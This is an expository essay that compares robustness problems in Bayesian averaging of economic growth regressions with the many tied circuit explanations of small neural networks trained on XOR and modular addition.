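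Ciccone and Jarociński (2010), in *Determinants of Economic Growth*, repeated the 2004 analysis with three versions of the table, keeping the period (1960 to 1996) and the 67 candidate variables. Version 6.0 is the one that Sala-i-Martin and colleagues had used. Some inclusion probabilities hardly moved between versions, while others went from near certainty to almost nothing:

| Variable | Version 6.0 | Version 6.1 | Version 6.2 |
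|---|---|---|---|
| Primary schooling, 1960 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Income per head, 1960 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| East Asian country | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| African country | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Price of investment goods | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Share of land in the tropics | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Fertility, 1960s | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Malaria, 1960s | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

By the 2004 criterion (a posterior probability above the prior probability), 23 variables were robust under version 6.1 or 6.2, and 13 of these were robust under only one. Of the ten variables with a probability above one half in at least one of these versions, eight changed by more than 40 percentage points, so borderline cases don't explain the disagreement. Malaria met the criterion only with the oldest data, but it had already entered policy debate through the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who had used the 2004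 finding to estimate the disease's cost.

The growth rates had not changed much between versions 6.1 and 6.2, with a correlation of 0.935. The problem is how strongly the weights depend on fit. With 88 countries, the 2004 formula raises a model's sum of squared errors to the power −44. If a revision lowers that sum by 1.5% for every model containing some variable, that variable's probability nearly doubles relative to the others.

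Ciccone and Jarociński show how sensitive inclusion probabilities are to differences in fit by allowing only one variable per regression. With version 6.1, years of openness to trade had an R² of 0.33 and an inclusion probability of 84%, while the sixth-best variable had an R² of 0.25 and an inclusion probability of 0.6%. With version 6.2, the inclusion probability of years of openness fell to 3%, and that of the East Asia indicator rose from 6% to 97%.

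Errors of this kind mostly do not average out over thousands of models, because a few models get most of the weight. With three variables per regression, each variable appears in 2,145 models, but the fit of the best 1% of them, about twenty models, was enough to explain nearly all the differences in inclusion probability.

Overlap among the variables accounts for only part of the instability. Ciccone and Jarociński also computed the probability that at least one variable from a group belongs in the model. A few groups were much steadier than their members. The indicators for East Asia and Africa swapped places between versions 6.1 and 6.2, yet the probability that some regional indicator belongs stayed between 0.89 and 0.94 in all three versions. The education group was also fairly steady. But between versions 6.1 and 6.2, the probability for the population growth group rose from 0.15 to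 0.92, and the probability for the climate group fell from 0.84 to 0.14.

Ciccone and Jarociński then generated 30 artificial data sets by adding small random errors to the version 6.1 growth rates, keeping the correlation with the original rates at about 0.98. Close to half of the 67 variables met the 2004 criterion in some of these data sets and failed it in others. They concluded that the margins of error in income data are too large for an analysis that starts without assumptions about which variables matter.

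### Stability at the price of fewer findings

Feldkircher and Zeugner (2012), in *The impact of data revisions on the robustness of growth determinants*, replied that much of the instability came from the particular set-up. The three versions of the data covered 88, 84 and 79 countries, so the comparison mixed the effects of revised figures with those of a changed sample. According to Steel, using the same countries throughout roughly halved the changes.

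That cannot be the whole explanation. Ciccone and Jarociński had also compared version 6.2 with World Bank income data for the same 87 countries from 1975 to 1996. The inclusion probability of the price of investment goods was 0.97 with one source and 0.24 with the other.

Feldkircher and Zeugner's other remedy was to put a prior on g, called a hyper-g prior, and let the data inform its value. Noisy data then lead to a smaller g. Steel reports that in three data sets, two of them on growth, the values of g that suited the data best were between about 15 and 50, far below the 1,190 to 4,489 that a standard rule for fixing g gives.

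A smaller g makes the weights less sensitive to small changes in fit. With 88 countries, if R² rises from 0.85 to 0.86, the formula above increases the model's weight about 20-fold when g is 4,489, but only about 9-fold when g is 20. Adding a variable that doesn't improve the fit divides the weight by 67 with the larger g and by 4.6 with the smaller. More models, including larger ones, therefore keep some weight, and small revisions to the data no longer overturn the result.

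Ciccone and Jarociński repeated their calculations with the random inclusion probability that Ley and Steel recommend, which makes the model size uncertain. This change by itself did not alter their conclusions. It makes the results less dependent on the expected model size but leaves the weights just as sensitive to fit.

Rockey and Temple (2015), in *Growth econometrics for agnostics and true believers*, instead gave up some of the neutrality by putting initial income and indicators for world regions in every model and averaging only over the other variables. This also made the results steadier across versions of the table. Requiring these variables is a substantive but fairly conventional assumption. The regional indicators are hard to interpret because economists may have drawn the regions with growth already in mind.

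As a side effect, both remedies made the inclusion probabilities for 1960 to 1996 so even that hardly any variable stood out. Feldkircher and Zeugner, and also Rockey and Temple, called this "robust ambiguity". That seems a fair description of the evidence, but it is a much weaker finding than the 18 significant variables of 2004. Stability alone is also a poor measure of success, since a procedure that gave every variable the same probability regardless of the data would be perfectly stable.

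Bruns and Ioannidis (2020), in *Determinants of economic growth*, combined the two remedies and asked whether the relevant variables depend on the period. They used 63 countries and 37 variables, five of which were in every model. For growth over 35 years, a variable counted as relevant if its inclusion probability exceeded its prior value of 0.218. Only being landlocked qualified in 1960–1995, and nothing did in 1965–2000. Nine variables qualified in 1975–2010, including population, which had the highest probability at 0.82, and several measures of education, investment and demography.

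The prior on model size seems to have mattered little here. Bruns and Ioannidis used a random inclusion probability, and when they changed the expected model size from 12 to 7, the rankings of the variables correlated at 0.93 or above. The choice of period mattered far more. Rankings from periods that started five years apart correlated at only 0.51 to 0.66, even though the periods shared 30 of their 35 years.

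Bruns and Ioannidis argue that the causes of growth probably changed, because the rankings drifted gradually and because even land area, which is easy to measure, gained support. They cannot say what changed, and with correlations this low between such similar periods, a good deal of the difference could be noise.

### Near-duplicates and substitutes

Giving every variable or model equal prior weight can favor ideas that appear on the list in many versions. Suppose a list contains ten measures of schooling and one of climate, each with a prior inclusion probability of 0.1. The prior probability that at least one measure of schooling belongs in the regression is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, against 0.10 for climate. Schooling's probability is higher only because economists have thought of more ways to measure it. A list of candidate circuits that contained a hundred trivial variants of one circuit would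 have the same problem.

Dilution priors correct this by making near-duplicates share their prior weight. Durlauf, Kourtellos and Tan introduced to growth economics a version that gives each theory the same prior probability and divides it among the possible sets of that theory's variables. A set's share is proportional to the determinant of its correlation matrix. For a single variable the determinant is 1, and for two variables with correlation r it is 1 − r².

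If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, the set containing both has a weight of 0.19, compared with 1 for each measure alone. With a prior probability of 0.5 for schooling as a whole, the inclusion probabilities are then 0.51 for A, 0.46 for B, and 0.95 for at least one of them. These fall between the results under the other two priors.

The dilution prior did not stop data revisions from changing the results. When Ciccone and Jarociński applied it to groups of related variables, the inclusion probability for natural resources still fell from 0.91 under version 6.1 to 0.42 under version 6.2. The prior remains useful when many candidate variables overlap, and economists continue to use it. For example, Opatrny, Opatrny and colleagues (2026) averaged models under a dilution prior in *Optimal Inflation Rate* to find out which modelling choices explain the disagreement among 777 published estimates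 of the best long-run inflation rate.

To show which variables replace one another, economists use measures of jointness. Steel describes one, which he proposed with Ley in 2007, that divides the probability that both variables are in the model by the probability that exactly one is. Values above 1 indicate complements, which tend to appear together, and values below 1 indicate substitutes. Doppelhofer and Weeks proposed another:

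J = ln [ P(both) × P(neither) / (P(A only) × P(B only)) ]

In the schooling example, Ley and Steel's ratio is 0.16 under the equal prior and 0.02 when each variable has a prior probability of 0.1. Both values indicate substitutes, but part of the difference comes from the priors, which alone give ratios of 0.5 and 0.06. Doppelhofer and Weeks's measure, for which values below zero indicate substitutes, is −4.1 in both cases because independent prior probabilities cancel out of it. Its drawback is that it is undefined when a variable is in every model or in none.

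In two growth data sets, Ley and Steel found complements only among the important variables. Substitutes were much more common, but mostly among variables that mattered little.

### Averaging when every candidate is wrong

Bayes' theorem divides the probability among the models on the list, which makes most sense if one of them is true. Economists don't believe that about linear growth regressions, so Steel reads the prior as a belief about which models are useful proxies for the truth. Some theory supports this reading. With g-priors and enough data, the weight tends, under certain conditions, to settle on the model closest to the process that generated the data. An inclusion probability is then the probability that a variable belongs to the best approximation on the list.

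The single explanation that fits best may still be a bad summary. Suppose a network handles 55 of 100 prompts by mechanism P and the other 45 by mechanism Q. An explanation that describes only P assigns probability 0.8 to the network's behaviour on each of the 55 prompts and 0.2 on each of the 45. An explanation that describes only Q does the reverse. With even prior odds, the posterior odds in favour of P are 4⁵⁵/4⁴⁵ = 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Bayesian averaging therefore gives almost no weight to the explanation that describes Q, although it is right about nearly half of the prompts.

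Stacking chooses the weights by how well the candidates predict in combination. The analyst fits each candidate with one observation left out, records the probability it gives to that observation, and repeats this for all of them. The weights wⱼ, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1, are those that maximise

Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ wⱼ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mⱼ) ]

where y₋ᵢ stands for all the data except observation i. In the example, stacking gives P a weight of 0.58 and Q a weight of 0.42. With more prompts in the same proportions these weights would stay put, while the Bayesian odds would become even more extreme.

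Stacking weights are not probabilities that a candidate is true, so their sums are not inclusion probabilities and should not be reported as such. A candidate that is nearly as good as the best one can get a weight of zero if it adds nothing to the mixture. If two candidates always make the same predictions, any division of the weight between them scores equally well, so stacking cannot resolve non-identifiability.

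### Tests for an averaged claim

Anyone who reports an inclusion probability should give the prior probability beside it and repeat the calculation under priors different enough that the result could change. For the growth regressions, this would have required computing all four combinations of g and w in the table above, because the two that economists published agree with each other. The same advice applies to a claim about an attention head, where the prior may be implicit in a sparsity penalty or in the list of circuits that the search can reach.

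The analyst should also perturb the data by about the size of their known errors and rerun everything. Reporting how many candidates supply, say, 90% of the weight helps because a result that depends on a few of them can reverse after a small change in fit. Where candidates overlap, the analyst should report the group's probability alongside those of its members. If a result becomes stable just because all the probabilities have moved close together, it supports only a claim of ignorance.

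A claim that passes these tests may still hold only for the sample used. Primary schooling had the best record of any policy variable across the three versions of the Penn World Table, with a probability of 1.00 under version 6.2. But Ciccone and Jarociński found a probability of 0.10 for growth from 1975 to 1996, using income data from the same version. The comparable check for a circuit is to test it on a different family of prompts that should use the same mechanism.

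Predicting new data tests the average as a whole well but its parts only weakly. Steel cites a study of African growth by Moser and Hofmarcher, who compared a uniform prior with two priors that account for related variables. All three gave about equally good predictions but very different inclusion probabilities.

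## A small XOR network whose explanations can all be listed

Evidence can favour some growth regressions over others because they fit the data to different degrees, but when several explanations of a neural network all fit perfectly, fit gives no reason to prefer any of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) examines how many explanations can tie in this way. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to list the candidate explanations and test each one. The networks were plain stacks of neurons without attention heads, and they learned Boolean functions such as XOR, which takes two inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

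An explanation of such a network states which logic gates it computes and which neurons compute each gate. Researchers can search for an explanation by starting with either the gates or the neurons.

### Finding the circuit first, or the algorithm first

In the strategy Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", the researcher first looks for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself with zero error, and then tries to read it as a set of logic gates. A reading assigns gates to the parts of the circuit and translates the neurons' activations into 0s and 1s. It passes if the translated activations match what the gates would compute.

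The other strategy is "what-then-where". The researcher proposes an algorithm, such as "compute OR and AND, then output 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0", and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. To test the chosen neurons, the researcher uses an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input but copies in the activations those neurons had on another input. The network's output should match what the algorithm gives when the corresponding intermediate value is swapped in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match, and a perfect mapping scores 100%.

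To see why the swaps are a stricter test, suppose a network computes XOR with two hidden neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 whenever A − B is above 0.3.

| Inputs | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

If a neuron counts as "on" above 0.5, A computes OR, B computes AND, and the output is "A and not B". But if a researcher counts A as on above 0.9 and B as on above 0.1, A computes AND, B computes OR, and the output is "B and not A". Both readings are correct for all four inputs, but they differ in which neuron computes OR and which computes AND.

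If we run the network on the input 0, 1 and copy in A's value from 1, 1, A rises from 0.8 to 1.0 and the output stays at 1. This is expected if A computes OR, because OR is 1 for both inputs. If A computed AND, its value would change from 0 to 1 and the output would drop to 0. The swap therefore rules out the explanation that A is the AND gate.

### 45,543 explanations

For one small XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 perfect readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. When they started from algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect mappings. That search covered only two candidate algorithms, so the smaller number doesn't show that the causal test removes most of the ambiguity.

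Other networks had the same problem. Makou and colleagues describe the number of explanations as growing dramatically with network size. Méloux and colleagues also varied the length of training, added noise, and trained networks on several Boolean functions at once, and still found multiple explanations. They counted 3,209 circuits in part of a larger network trained to classify handwritten digits.

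The XOR network has only four possible inputs, so there was no sampling error for more data to reduce.

### The posterior is the prior, restricted to the survivors

A pass-or-fail criterion has a simple effect on a Bayesian analysis. Treat the likelihood of an explanation as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Bayes' theorem then gives each surviving explanation e

P(e | pass) = P(e) / Σₛ P(s), summed over all survivors s

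and gives every other explanation zero. The test has done real work by eliminating the failures, but the survivors keep the relative weights they had before anyone ran it. If all explanations start out equal, each of the 45,543 ends up with a probability of about 0.002%.

"Equal weights" is ambiguous because each explanation combines a circuit with a reading. Suppose one circuit has 10 perfect readings and another has 990. Weighting every explanation equally gives the first circuit 1% of the total weight and the second 99%, while weighting every circuit equally gives each 50%. A neuron found only in the second circuit would have an inclusion probability of 0.99 or 0.50 depending on the weighting, even though the evidence is the same.

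Equal weight per circuit seems the better default, for the same reason that economists use dilution priors when a list contains many measures of one thing. A circuit may have 990 readings only because the test constrains them loosely. Larger circuits probably have more readings because they contain more neurons to interpret. Equal weight per explanation would therefore tend to favour larger circuits, even though most researchers prefer small ones. The test results can't settle this choice, because it is a choice of prior.

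Some claims don't depend on the prior. If all 85 circuits contained a particular neuron, its inclusion probability would be 1 under any prior, but if only some of them contained it, a suitable prior could make that probability almost anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper from largely the same group, accordingly recommends that researchers report the whole set of tied explanations instead of picking one.

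### Choosing the smallest circuit

Many incompatible circuits are both faithful and minimal, so preferring sparser circuits does not single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone reproduces this behaviour when the other is ablated to zero. The circuit containing both nodes also reproduces it.

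Minimality rules out the circuit with both nodes and leaves A and B tied. The two nodes are interchangeable, so any prior that treats them alike gives each remaining circuit 50%.

When an intervention sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0 because A is not part of it. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit that contains only A in the same way. The only circuit that predicts every result correctly is the one with both nodes, which the preference for small circuits had ruled out. Preferring sparsity is reasonable when the aim is a short description, but here it is a bad guide to what the network does.

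Training networks to be sparse does not help much either. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that, in small networks that learned Boolean tasks, methods that induce sparsity, such as a penalty on weight size, correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

### Finer comparisons and stricter causal tests

A circuit can give the right answer of 0 or 1 while its raw output differs from the network's, so comparing raw outputs might separate the candidates. The online series *Which Circuit is it?* tried this on another tiny XOR network. According to *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, one of its posts, two leading circuits stayed tied even on noisy inputs and inputs far outside the normal range.

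Interventions inside the circuits then slightly favoured one of the two. Extreme interventions were less useful. Nearly every candidate passed those inside the circuit, probably because the neurons had reached their maximum output and no longer responded to differences. Extreme values outside the circuit changed the network's behaviour in ways that none of the candidates predicted, so the excluded neurons were relevant.

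*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the next post, treated each circuit as a single unit and swapped it between runs on different inputs. Several candidates scored perfectly on both sufficiency and necessity for the behaviour. Scores for the influence of the rest of the network singled out one set of neurons, which had also been slightly ahead before, but several sets of connections among those neurons still tied on every score. This is only one toy network, but it suggests that claims about neurons may be easier to establish than claims about the connections between them.

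*The Dead Salmons* proves that if at least one candidate explanation answers every query correctly, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. This assumes a fixed list of candidates, but researchers often add candidates too.

A network may not store an algorithm's intermediate values in individual neurons, so researchers often look for them in combinations of neurons. They use an alignment map, a function that converts a layer's activations into new variables whose values they can swap. Most studies allow only linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm.

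They also found such maps in practice. With non-linear maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on indirect object identification, a task they cannot do. If an untrained network passes the test as easily as a trained one, passing has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is no evidence that the network learned the algorithm.

Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly, which may not always be true. In Bayesian terms, the restriction is a prior that gives nonlinear maps zero weight. A prior whose penalty grew gradually with a map's complexity would be less drastic. It has some support, since Sutter and colleagues found that the maps could be simpler as training progressed, but they see no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity.

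### When equivalent circuits arise

Méloux and colleagues found that training on more tasks did not make explanations unique, although it might be expected to leave fewer spare neurons and therefore fewer alternatives. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness* reports that wider hidden layers produced significantly more equivalent circuits and that task complexity strongly predicted how many there were. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits.

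That last result suggests caution about the figure of 45,543. XOR is a very simple task, so the count may be a poor guide to harder tasks. Many of the perfect circuits may also be variants of one pathway with different unnecessary parts attached, in which case they differ less than their number implies.

Some explanations also differ only in their level of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself and that other levels of abstraction yield other interpretations. Interpretations therefore cannot be unique, and the paper argues for testing whether two of them are equivalent. This is a useful correction, but it does not resolve cases like the example above, where A is the OR gate in one explanation and the AND gate in another.

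Although researchers cannot list every explanation of a language model, they can list every subset of a small group of its neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this for two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("which country?"). This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, France, to the final one, Paris. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons to see whether two groups with no neuron in common could each have this effect.

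They could for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the models were less confident and 4 of the 13 on which they were more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence is a hypothesis to test on new questions. The experiment also tested what is enough to change an answer, which is easier than reproducing the whole behaviour.

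Similarly, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports complete circuits in language models that perform well but share little structure. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. In such cases, a suitable test could still tell the candidates apart.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider three responses to their results. Researchers could adopt stricter criteria, accept that several valid explanations may coexist (as theories do in some sciences), or require less of explanations. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, but the lack of one is a problem for someone who wants to understand the network.

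The pragmatic reply is partly right, because all 45,543 explanations correctly predict the network's output on the four inputs. But the definition of XOR does too, without any study of the network's internals. An internal explanation is useful for predicting what happens in new conditions, where the tied explanations can give different predictions.

In the network with two copies of X, suppose an engineer wants to switch off the behaviour by ablating A. Under the circuit that contains only A, this should work, but under the other two circuits it should fail. The predicted chance of success is one in three if all three circuits have equal weight, and one in two if the weight is split equally between the two minimal circuits. The ablation actually fails, because B still carries the signal.

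Control therefore requires the surviving explanations to agree about the planned intervention, though there can be more than one of them. Where they disagree, the researcher can often perform the intervention and see what happens, an option that economists comparing countries rarely have. The problem is harder when nobody knows which intervention would distinguish the explanations. *The Dead Salmons* describes this as an open problem for larger networks, where a backup pathway may become active only in some contexts.

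## Modular addition: rival accounts of the same learned skill

The XOR study looked for every explanation of one small network. Modular addition allows a different comparison, because researchers have trained many thousands of networks on it and examined how they solve it. The task is to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number p. With p = 7, 5 + 4 gives 2. There are only p² inputs, so researchers can test a network on all of them.

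### The clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons does this for p = 113. (Grokking is the delay between memorising the training examples and getting new ones right.) The network places the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, and adds them by adding their angles. For a frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and the network represents it by cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers using the identities

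cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

and the output layer gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the right answer.

For 5 + 4 with p = 7 and k = 1, each step around the circle is 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The table shows the scores for every answer with k = 1, with k = 2 (where each step is twice as large), and with the two scores added together.

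| Answer c | 2 | 1 or 3 | 0 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Sum | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |

A single frequency gives the right answer only a slightly higher score than the neighbouring answers. With p = 113 and k = 1, the gap would be about 0.0015. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores across frequencies widens the gap.

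The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, explains 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of these frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Four more networks, trained from other random seeds, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks.

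### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a slightly different network can add in another way. They used p = 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention is constant, so that it gives the same weight to every token. Constant attention cannot multiply the two inputs together, as the clock requires, but it can average them. The midpoint of the two points on the circle is

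cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The part in square brackets depends only on the sum, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. These lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name "pizza".

The angle in the brackets is only half of what the network needs. Its neurons can double it, because they can compute absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, describe this step in more detail. In their account, each neuron computes the area of one rectangle under a trigonometric curve, and together the neurons approximate an integral. The score for answer c is then

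|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. With p = 7 and k = 1, the right answer scores 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, while a clock would give it 1 in both cases. When the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. Another frequency can help. With k = 2, the right answer scores 0.62 for 5 + 4 and 0.90 for 6 + 3.

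Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the two methods apart. Their measure, distance irrelevance, divides the spread of the correct answer's logit among inputs with the same difference a − b by its spread over all inputs. It is near 0 if the difference determines the logit, as in the pizza method. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.

Gradient symmetricity, their other measure, is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two input embeddings. The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the embeddings, so it treats them symmetrically and should score close to 100%. The constant-attention network scored 99.4% and the other network scored 33.4%. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention network's embeddings, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock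 formula explained 75%.

That 75% shows how similar the two accounts' predictions are. By the formulas above, the clock formula would explain about 81% of the variance even in an ideal pizza network, because the extra factor varies only between 0 and 1. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues found therefore favours the clock for their network, but less strongly than it first appears.

### Between the two

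Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with attention M′ = αM + (1 − α)J to see when each method appears. Here M is the learned attention, J is constant attention, and α, the attention rate, is a random number between 0 and 1. At a fixed width, networks changed fairly abruptly from pizzas to clocks as α rose. Wider networks changed at a higher α, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the greater capacity of their linear layers. Some networks fell in between, possibly because some of their circles worked as clocks and others as pizzas.

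This comparison covers only networks whose embeddings were clearly circular. These networks made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks' embeddings looked like lines or more complicated curves when plotted.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, attribute the odd shapes to the frequencies of the principal components being plotted. A plot of two components shows a circle if they have the same frequency and a looping curve if they don't. This seems right about the plots, but it may not account for all of the excluded networks, because the circularity score that Zhong and colleagues used only requires each component to follow a single wave, whatever its frequency.

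### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of implementing one abstract algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. That theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The networks use a looser version. Each frequency gives positive scores to a set of answers, and only the right answer is in every set. In the table for 5 + 4, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so only the right answer, 2, is in both sets.

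This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues estimate that a network with about ln p random frequencies has an even chance of scoring the right answer above every other by at least 16% of the maximum score. For p = 113, ln p is 4.7, close to the five frequencies in Nanda's main network. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for moduli up to 4,999.

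McCracken and colleagues tested the account on networks with one to four layers, training ten for each combination of learning rate and weight decay. They replaced the neurons with fitted waves and counted a combination as a success only if all ten networks kept 100% accuracy. Many combinations passed, across all three architectures (MLPs and transformers with learned or constant attention). This is good evidence that waves of a few frequencies can describe what the neurons do. It doesn't show that clocks and pizzas are the same, and McCracken and colleagues accept that quite different circuits can implement the abstract algorithm.

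Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock doesn't occur naturally in these architectures. They group the first-layer neurons by frequency and ask what shape a group's inputs form over all 3,481 pairs of numbers when p = 59. A neuron's input is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are its phases. They prove that if every neuron has φ = ψ, the points form the pizza's disc, and that if the phases are independent, the points form a torus (the surface of a ring), which keeps the positions of a and b separate. Neither case gives the clock's circle, in which all pairs with the same sum share one point.

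They then examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a pizza and a clock. They plotted one frequency group from each network. In both cases, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance and the points formed a disc. According to the paper's appendix, they also trained 703 networks of each of four architectures: the two transformers, an MLP that adds the two embeddings, and an MLP that receives them side by side. In a separate test of shape, they used 100 seeds per model, with one to three layers. In the first layer, the side-by-side MLPs had a torus and the other three architectures mostly had discs.

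Whether the two transformers count as the same depends on what one measures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared architectures using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical. For the inputs at which neurons respond most strongly, the distance between the two transformers was about a tenth of the distance between the two MLPs. For gradient symmetricity, it was more than half (0.78 against 1.35). They correctly stress that neither of Zhong's measures always separates the two transformers, but the distributions of gradient symmetricity are still far apart.

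The two groups also studied different stages of the computation. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza by its pattern of outputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look mainly at the inputs to the first MLP layer. A network could have a disc in those inputs and still produce outputs that depend little on a − b. One possible contributor to this, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mention, is that in transformers with learned attention, a few first-layer neurons already carry a term in a + b, which requires multiplication. The evidence supports the claim that the two transformers have very similar first-layer representations more strongly than the claim that they run the same algorithm.

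Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also propose that all four architectures compute the same map from a torus to a circle. The claim is probably correct but rules out very little, since any network that represents its inputs as points on circles and adds them correctly must compute some version of that map.

### How often each claim holds

The claims in these papers are about different levels of description, and some recur across networks much more than others.

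| Claim | How often it holds |
|---|---|
| A few frequencies do the work | 2 to 5 frequencies in all 26 networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay and analysed; 5 to 9 in 6 trained with dropout; fails in one-layer MLPs with one-hot inputs |
| A given frequency is one of them | About 10% of 100,000 MLPs, for each frequency (McCracken and colleagues) |
| The first layer forms a disc | Most networks in three architectures, but not in MLPs that receive the embeddings side by side (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) |
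| The outputs follow the clock formula | Depends on attention rate and width (Zhong and colleagues) |
| A given neuron handles a given frequency | No more often than chance, if all neurons start from the same random distribution |

The claim that networks use few frequencies holds across seeds, moduli and numbers of transformer layers. It fails when a one-layer MLP receives each number as a one-hot vector (all zeros except for a single 1) instead of a learned embedding. McCracken and colleagues found that such networks use every available frequency, and that adding a layer or a learned embedding sharply reduces the number. They don't know why. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports all 11 possible frequencies among the 512 neurons of a one-hot network with modulus 23.

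The frequencies a network appears to use also depend on which transform the analyst chooses. For modular multiplication, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks seem to use nearly all frequencies under the usual Fourier transform, which is suited to addition, but only a few under the one suited to multiplication. An analyst who had tried only the usual transform would have reported a different and much messier mechanism.

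The frequencies a network uses vary widely even when only the seed changes. Nanda and colleagues list the frequencies of five networks trained with p = 109. The networks use 16 different frequencies in total, and no frequency appears in more than two networks. Seven of the ten pairs of networks have no frequency in common. The average Jaccard index, computed on frequencies instead of edges, is 0.08.

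He and colleagues explain this variation for one-hot networks. Frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the one that starts with the largest magnitude and the best-aligned phases tends to dominate. Because those starting values are random, which frequency dominates is also random.

Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, found that no particular set of frequencies is needed for fast learning. They trained a modified transformer with p = 113, using their chosen set of frequencies and five random sets of five, and it generalised in all ten runs with each set. This took an average of 720 epochs with the chosen set and 760 to 880 with the random ones. They set the frequencies only at the start and did not identify the circuits the networks ended up with.

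The choice of frequencies isn't completely free, though. Among the 100,000 MLPs trained with modulus 91, those that used frequency 2 were less likely to use 1 or 4. Economists would call these frequencies substitutes. As with the two measures of schooling, you can't see this relationship from how often each one is used on its own. With modulus 66, networks were also more likely to use frequencies that share a factor with the modulus.

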